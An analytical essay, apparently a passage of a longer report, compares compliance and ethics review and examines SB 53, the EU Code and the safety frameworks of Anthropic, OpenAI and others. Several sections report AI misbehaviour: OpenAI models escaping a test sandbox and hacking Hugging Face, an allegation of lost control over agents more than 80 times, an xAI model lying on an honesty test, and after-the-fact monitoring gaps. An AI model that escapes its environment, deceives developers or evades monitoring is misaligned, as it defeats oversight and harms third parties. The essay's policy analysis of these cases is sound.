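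The Sentencing Commission made a similar compromise in 2010. It extended the discount on fines to some companies whose senior managers had been involved in a crime, provided that, among other conditions, the people who run the compliance program have "direct reporting obligations" to the board or one of its committees. A compliance officer can meet this condition and still work in the legal department.

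Some experienced company lawyers think separating compliance from the legal department is a mistake. Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued in *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (2010) that compliance depends on knowing what the law requires, and that a general counsel usually has more standing with executives than a compliance officer does. Splitting the work can leave two departments investigating the same complaint, or each assuming the other is. A lawyer in charge of compliance also brings legal privilege and a professional duty to report serious violations upwards.

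There is little evidence about which arrangement prevents more misconduct. A 2013 survey of nearly 800 American and British executives, which Stucke cites, found that about 80% of their companies had a chief compliance officer, and that formal reporting to the board had become less common since the year before. The survey did not compare the results of different arrangements. McKendall and her colleagues tested every part of the guidelines' recommended program except the appointment of a specific person to run it.

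Pfizer's later record also can't show whether changing the reporting line affected how its managers behaved. The company made the change while under a five-year agreement with many other requirements and government oversight, and it had just paid an enormous penalty. Any of these could have changed the managers' behaviour.

This dispute is separate from the one between law and ethics, though Lewis Morris, then chief counsel to the health inspector general, blurred the two when he said that lawyers tell a company whether it can do something and compliance tells it whether it should. Most compliance officers don't make that second judgment. Pfizer's agreement, for example, was mainly about following the rules of federal health programs. An independent compliance officer at an AI developer would check the companion mode against the chatbot statutes and, like the lawyer, find little wrong with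 it for adults.

The argument about conflicts of interest does carry over. An ethics reviewer who answers to the general counsel, and whose memos could be used against the company, is in the same awkward position as the compliance officer in the drug company, and perhaps a worse one, because no regulator requires her work. Direct access to the board would help her for the same reason it helps a compliance officer, but it would not help either of them decide what counts as an unacceptable harm.

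### When a penalty replaces a moral reason

Another worry is that if a company starts to treat legal penalties as the price of causing harm, its staff may feel less obliged to avoid harm for other reasons. Economists call this *crowding out*.

The best-known experiment took place at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay with them. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centers then began charging parents 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

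The number of late parents roughly doubled in the centers that introduced a fine, and it stayed high after they removed the fine in the seventeenth week. Lateness hardly changed in the four comparison centers.

One explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on a teacher into a service that parents could buy, and that ending the charge didn't bring their guilt back. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that depends less on morality. Parents may have feared that a center would do something drastic about persistent lateness, such as refusing to keep their child, and then learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was about $3. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, which have different implications for a company. If parents had merely learned that the penalty was small, a larger fine might have solved the problem.

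The finding has held up as a possible effect of fines, but not as a general law. It rests on ten centers in one city, and exact field replications are rare. The closest parallel involving organizations comes from Norway, where hospitals could charge local authorities that failed to find places for patients who were ready to leave. Holmås and colleagues (2010), in *Does Monetary Punishment Crowd Out Pro-Social Motivation?*, found that patients stayed in the hospital longer when the charge applied.

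Other small penalties have worked well. In 2002 Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90%. The public largely supported the charge, which came with a campaign about litter, so it may have reinforced a moral reason that people already accepted. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed about 50 experiments and found that incentives sometimes weakened people's concern for others and sometimes strengthened it. How people interpret a penalty seems to matter as much as its size.

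An experiment by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, more closely resembles a company's release decision. Participants imagined managing a factory in a polluting industry whose members had agreed to run equipment that cleaned their emissions. Some faced a weak system of inspections and fines for breaking the agreement, and others faced none. Those facing weak penalties cooperated less than those facing none, and were more likely to see the choice as a business decision than an ethical one. Stronger penalties increased cooperation among people who were already thinking in business terms.

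This result fits the worry about merged review better than the day-care fines do, because it concerns the kind of question people think they are answering. But it comes from a laboratory exercise with imaginary pollution and no colleagues, careers or real money involved. It also offers some support to both sides, since a penalty that is too small may be worse than none, while a large one can produce good behavior even in people who have stopped thinking about ethics.

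Stucke thinks the sentencing discount exposes companies to crowding out, and he describes a second way it may narrow their thinking. A company that spends money to earn a discount wants to know exactly what it must do. It will press the government for standards that an outsider can apply quickly, cheaply and predictably, and it will copy programs that have already passed. Judgment about an unfamiliar harm can't be assessed that way, so a company could end up with a checklist even if everyone who designed the program wanted something better.

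As an easy precaution against the effect that Tenbrunsel and Messick found, a merged office could ask reviewers to write down whether a release is acceptable before the lawyers tell them what the law requires and how large the fine would be. Whether this would change any decisions is an open question, but a company could test it by alternating the order across a few dozen product reviews.

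## What frontier AI laws require and what they leave to the developer

In such a test, the lawyers at a company that builds the most capable AI models would have four main sets of rules to explain: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These rules are mostly about disasters. They require a developer to write down how it manages severe risks and to do what it wrote, but they largely let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

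### What each set of rules requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the most capable general-purpose models, and Governor Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

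Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of *catastrophic risk*, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

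- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Each condition in the definition excludes some harms. Widespread dependence on a companion mode does not count, because that harm builds up gradually and is not a single incident. If a model gave thousands of people bad medical advice, that would normally not count either, however many of them died, because bad advice is not on the list.

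In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

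SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, but the law doesn't set a minimum for their use. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state required this when *Illinois Raises the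 Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) was published.

The European Code helps developers meet duties under the EU's AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The Act uses the term *systemic risk*, and its definition is broader than California's, with no minimum number of deaths. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

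Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer must always assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people) and look for others. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and usually has to let independent evaluators test the model. It sends most of its paperwork to the regulator, while California requires developers to publish much more.

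California's SB 53 leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments when making that decision, but it may still release a model after reviewing an alarming assessment.

SB 53 also protects some worried employees better than others. It bars retaliation against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A safety researcher who fears that a model could escape its developer's control therefore has a legal route to the board, while a colleague who thinks the companion mode will hurt lonely adults has one only if the company provides it. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, so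 it doesn't cover ethical objections to a lawful product.

### Harms inside and outside the laws

A compliance office has to check more than the frontier laws. California passed more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists compliance dates from January 2026 through 2028. Another statute may therefore specifically address a harm that SB 53 leaves out. If none does, someone may still be able to sue under an older, general law, but such laws rarely require a developer to assess the risk beforehand.

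| Harm | SB 53 | European Code | Other US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people | Developer must assess the risk | Developer must assess the risk | Criminal and liability law |
| A model hacks a company and does modest damage | Too small by itself | Relevant to larger risks of cyberattack or loss of control | Nuisance and unfair competition law |
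| Children become dependent on a chatbot | Not covered | Developer decides whether it is systemic | Companion chatbot laws in some states |
| Adults become dependent on a chatbot | Not covered | Developer decides whether it is systemic | Disclosure rules and general consumer protection law |
| Workers lose their jobs to AI | Not covered | Developer decides whether it is systemic | Employers must give notice of many mass layoffs |
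| A small group uses AI to take political power | Not covered | Developer decides whether it is systemic | Antitrust and election law, in part |

Statutes specific to *emotional dependence* mostly cover minors. For adults, the main legal threat is a lawsuit under general law, like the one that eight states brought against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office has also sued, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the firm representing Kentucky in its chatbot case helped lead litigation over opioids and social media addiction. The opioid and social media cases took years and came after many people had been harmed, so the threat of a similar case may not lead a developer to change a product that is about to launch.

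SB 53 doesn't cover job loss, which is neither an injury nor property damage. Federal law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, and discrimination law limits how they choose whom to dismiss. Both duties fall on the employer, and the developer that sold the software does not have to estimate how many jobs the software will displace. A dismissed worker would also struggle to sue the developer, because selling a tool that does someone's job more cheaply is not normally a legal wrong.

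*Concentration of power* is harder to match with a statute. Antitrust law can punish a company that unlawfully monopolizes a market, and election law restricts some campaign tactics. But the law doesn't require developers to consider whether a leader could use their models to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to carry out an abuse. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity.

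The European Code comes closest to covering these harms. It lists risks to public mental health, risks to economic security, and risks from concentration of power as examples that a developer might identify, but the developer decides whether any of them is a systemic risk of its own model. Even so, the Code gives an office a reason to discuss job loss that SB 53 alone does not. This difference is what we would expect if the coverage claim is right, at least on paper.

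The laws also differ on persuasion. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion risks through other policies, such as limits on political campaigning with its tools. SB 53 allows this because persuasion is not on its list of dangerous conduct. The Code requires a developer to assess large-scale manipulation regardless of where the developer keeps its own policy on the subject.

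### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so an argument about whether a model is safe enough can become an argument about what the framework means. This happened within six weeks of the law taking effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken both its framework and SB 53.

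OpenAI had already responded in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so on this reading the safeguards weren't required. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

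Critics thought the original wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said so publicly, and *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, cites two other commentators who agreed with him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. That is some evidence that OpenAI's reading was not the obvious one, though it doesn't show what OpenAI intended.

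If the framework is read as requiring safeguards for internal use, OpenAI had probably not met the requirement. In a formal report on those safeguards, the company would need to show that they could prevent harm. The system card acknowledged a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model, which happened after the fact and so could not prevent harm.

OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as stand-ins. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it left the safeguards for autonomy off because it lacked evidence of that ability. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. A cautious reviewer would want to discuss this result, although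 it does not prove autonomy because experts were running the tests.

An ethical reviewer might have asked whether it was acceptable to let a model with uncertain autonomy work inside the company under monitoring that could only catch problems afterwards. She could reasonably have said yes, since OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months and believed the results pointed to a low tendency toward misalignment. But under OpenAI's reading of the framework, the condition didn't apply, so the company had no duty to show that the safeguards were good enough and no need to have that discussion.

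SB 53 excuses a false statement about a framework if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. That exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and fails to follow it can still owe a penalty, though a court would first have to decide what the framework meant.

No court has done so. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release had followed by early December 2026. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework.

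### The argument over the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The argument over the Preparedness Framework then shifted to the framework's highest level, "Critical".

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's threshold for Critical models. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. OpenAI had written that it would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

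Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, both thought the models appeared to meet the definition, but Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. Calvin read the promise to stop as requiring OpenAI to put safeguards in place before continuing, but the quoted text only requires OpenAI to have *specified* them, which it could do in a document.

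OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Johnston also returned to the February dispute, asking where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were, since the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. In a later post on critical cyber abilities, OpenAI described monitoring a model called Astra for risky actions and misalignment whenever it works as an agent, including in training and tests. This is close to what critics had wanted, but new safeguards alone don't show whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

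Even SB 53's duty to report incidents may not have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute also requires developers to report when a model uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment is not deception.

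Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but did not think the work was finished.

### Does enforcement reward vaguer promises?

A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. In August 2025, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Outsiders could easily see the conflict because the policy set a numerical limit. They could not have shown a breach if xAI had promised only to "consider honesty before release".

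SB 53 penalizes that difference, so a lawyer drafting a framework now has good reason to replace a firm limit with a promise to use judgment. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Johnston complained to Nolan that a company could satisfy the law by adopting a safety plan of its choice, being honest about it and changing it as needed.

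Gallagher argues that companies are already responding this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. Even careful observers can confuse the two kinds of document. In February Nolan reported the Midas Project's view that California law had made OpenAI's safety commitments binding, while in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. A company can keep its detailed promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another, though SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear.

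The law sets a few limits on what a framework can leave out. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover risks that could leave more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, even if the developer's own policy concentrates on larger risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

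It is harder to show that enforcement has caused companies to promise less. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the central promise in its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Competition is a simpler explanation for that change, since Anthropic's chief scientist said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but his account shows that a strict promise can distort judgment even when no regulator enforces it.

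A useful test would be to count the promises in each framework that an outsider could check, before and after SB 53. It would still have to separate the law's effect from the effect of growing competition.

Ambiguous rules seemed to help the American privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed, but a regulator decided what those rules meant. A developer that writes its own ambiguous rule can choose the interpretation that suits it, at least until a court disagrees.

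Illinois's audits may not fix this, because if a framework contains few firm promises, an auditor can honestly report that the company kept all of them. Gallagher would prefer standards written by an independent body, as in accounting. She also presents the opposing view of the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good technical rules. Both could be right, since an independent expert body could revise its standards faster than a legislature can.

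### Why compliance with SB 53 is not a full defense

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two laws, neither of them SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, traditionally something that affects a whole community, such as a polluted stream or a blocked road.

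A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under section 17200. But the complaint's central allegations are broader. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about how closely it monitored them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

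OpenAI has not accepted this account. Its spokesperson said that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case had only just begun in early December, so the lawsuit's claims remain allegations.

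The general laws let Bonta seek more than SB 53 does. Under SB 53 he can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In this case he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing legal remedies.

California began a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Who should bear the cost of a risky experiment is an ethical question, and the nuisance claim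 puts a version of it before a judge.

Bonta may still lose, since courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid maker in 2021. A company's lawyers can't confidently predict the result, which could make them more careful. They would have to advise a product team on what a judge might consider unfair or dangerous as well as on what SB 53 requires.

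Lawsuits also leave gaps, because they usually come after the harm and need a victim or a public official who can bring them. They therefore do more for people hurt by a hack or a chatbot than for workers whose jobs slowly disappear. The claim about misleading statements could also encourage companies to be vague about their safeguards, because that gives plaintiffs fewer statements to challenge. The nuisance claim doesn't have this problem, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing created, whatever the company had promised.

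## How AI developers divide legal compliance from safety decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary safety policy and a framework written to satisfy the law. This resembles the separation that critics of merged review want, but both of each company's documents are about catastrophes. How far each company has separated legal compliance from safety decisions depends on what each document covers and who makes the decisions under it.

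### What each pair of documents covers

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. In its summary, Anthropic says the framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

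Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic addresses the definitions in SB 53 and similar laws in separate compliance documents to keep the voluntary policy focused on the dangers the company considers most important.

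The two definitions only partly overlap. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but might be far too small to count as catastrophic under the voluntary policy. AI could also speed up one country's weapons research enough to upset the global balance of power without causing any single incident that SB 53 would count. The voluntary policy covers that risk through one of its four capability thresholds, which concerns AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

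None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, and another is about AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. The compliance framework is therefore the broader of the two documents on cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and the European Code. OpenAI uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. That framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and it doesn't depend on the amount of computing used to train a model.

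OpenAI describes some dangers in almost the same words in its compliance framework and its Preparedness Framework, but makes different promises about them. The compliance framework's top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, but only the Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt development at that level. Under the compliance framework, OpenAI may approve a model for further development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. A regulator who could enforce only the compliance framework would be holding OpenAI to a weaker promise.

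Neither pair of frameworks would help much with the companion mode, because they don't cover emotional dependence. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. In each pair, one framework covers legal duties and the other covers voluntary promises, but both address roughly the same kind of danger. A company could have both and still have nobody responsible for judging whether a lawful product is bad for its users.

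### Who approves a release

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other staff look for gaps in the evidence and reasoning. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's voluntary scaling policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.

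That decision includes an ethical judgment. The report has to explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both must approve the report. Requiring their approval here is sensible because such comparisons can let total risk gradually increase.

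Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusual combination of jobs: approving releases, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and receiving reports that someone has broken it. Anthropic has moved its statutory duties into another document, but under the voluntary policy the same officer does a kind of compliance work, for rules that Anthropic wrote itself, and helps make the ethical decision.

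There are some protections against a bad officer. Staff can report a suspected breach to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic (2026) also published a revised reporting policy in March 2026 that lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. That may help someone who is uneasy about a decision but not ready to accuse anyone.

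At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework allows the board to reverse that decision.

OpenAI's lawyers have their clearest formal role in maintaining the compliance framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership can propose changes, but the legal team oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Important changes then go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the European Code.

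OpenAI partly separates the staff who do this work. Safety specialists advise on whether to release a model, while lawyers manage the document that regulators will use to hold the company to its commitments. But OpenAI must also document why it considers a model's risks acceptable under the compliance framework, and it draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations to do so. The group's reasoning therefore informs both the release advice and the compliance documentation.

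OpenAI wrote its compliance framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Preparedness Framework voluntary. But the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for important details about who approves a release. A court might have to decide whether this reference makes the appendix part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow.

Neither company's framework explains who sets the pay or budget of its safety reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how independent they are.

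### Checking the procedure and checking the reasoning

Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

That reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it, and that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. If Anthropic had done all this, the reviewer could truthfully say that it had followed the procedure, even if its conclusion was reckless.

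The other kind of reviewer examines the conclusion. Anthropic sends outside experts a private version of the Risk Report with few or no redactions. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks further. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

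Anthropic has tried to make these reviewers independent. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve its choice.

The main weakness is that Anthropic is rarely required to commission this review. It is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the conclusions. A full public report on the same model would not require a review, presumably because outside researchers could check the reasoning themselves. Anthropic intends to make external review a regular practice, and since April 2026 the trust has been able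 to request one.

The review also comes late, because the experts receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. A critical review could embarrass the company and influence its next decision, but the reviewers can't block the current one. Anthropic hopes to finish external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

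In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold for automated research crossed if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. The company reasonably wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. But the same definition determines when outsiders must examine the company's reasoning, and a reviewer who checks only procedure would have no reason to object to the definition.

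Anthropic's early experience shows how much the two reviews can differ. In October 2024 it reported several cases in which it had not met every written requirement of its policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

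The delay was easy to detect and hardly mattered. Leaving out the testing methods was potentially much worse, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic thought that risk was low. The company extended the testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not rush, and began tracking the gaps in its methods. It also concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

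As part of that revision, Anthropic replaced some detailed testing instructions with general requirements. This probably made the policy better suited to a fast-moving science, but it also left less for a procedural reviewer to check, because deciding whether a test was "good enough" takes judgment. The more a policy relies on judgment, the more it needs someone outside the company to examine that judgment.

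OpenAI reviews its compliance framework at least once a year. It considers whether the framework is adequate and, for the European Code, plans how to correct any failure to follow it. Google DeepMind's annual review also covers whether its framework is appropriate and whether the company has followed it. Both companies address the two questions that Anthropic divides between its reviewers, but they assess themselves. OpenAI "may" seek outside opinions, and Google DeepMind involves external experts as needed.

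In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". Anthropic's voluntary policy requires more of the company on independent audits than SB 53 does.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a single document updated in April, lists "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" together in its three-sentence governance section. Elsewhere, it leaves the decision about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function", without identifying that function.

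In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, criticized the section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. But the researcher tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to publish a separate compliance framework, and considered the separate frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary.

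With a single document, outsiders don't have to work out which promises are legally binding, but it may also encourage vagueness. If Google relies on this framework to comply with SB 53, its lawyers have a reason to avoid naming a person or committee whose absence from a decision could count as a breach. This is speculation about motive, and the law may also have encouraged Google to be more specific, since the governance section was new in April.

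By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Microsoft's policy gave the final decision on deployment to executives responsible for its AI governance program, while Meta's gave it to a leadership team. xAI's policy provided for "risk owners" in areas such as cyberattacks.

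The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several of these arrangements with the European Code's provision on lines of responsibility. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but the institute found in its July 2026 index that developers' frameworks sometimes did not clearly assign authority for decisions.

The table applies the four senses of "separate" to what the six companies have published. The last three rows describe 2025 versions.

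| | Documents | Staff | Reporting lines | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate | An officer runs the voluntary policy | Some detail on complaints, little on pay or budgets | Chief executive and officer; board and trust in one case |
| OpenAI | Separate | Lawyers oversee the compliance framework; a safety group advises under both | Unclear | Leadership, after advice; the board can reverse it |
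| Google DeepMind | One | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers, unnamed | Escalation procedures, without details | Unnamed "governance function" |
| Microsoft | One | Unclear | Internal audit and board oversight | Executives responsible for AI governance |
| Meta | One | Reviewers from several fields | Unclear | Leadership team |
| xAI | One | Risk owners for particular areas | Unclear | Unclear |

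Companies reveal most about their documents and least about their reporting lines, which probably matter more to whether a reviewer feels able to object.

### How manipulation returned to OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's legal compliance document covers manipulation, but its voluntary policy does not. People often defend voluntary policies by saying they can cover harms the law ignores.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a tracked category. The category's highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. When OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, it planned to rely partly on monitoring how people used its models after release, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

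OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to deal with many of the effects of persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from examining them.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks in its compliance framework. OpenAI did not describe this as a change of mind. It very likely restored the category because the European Code requires it to assess manipulation.

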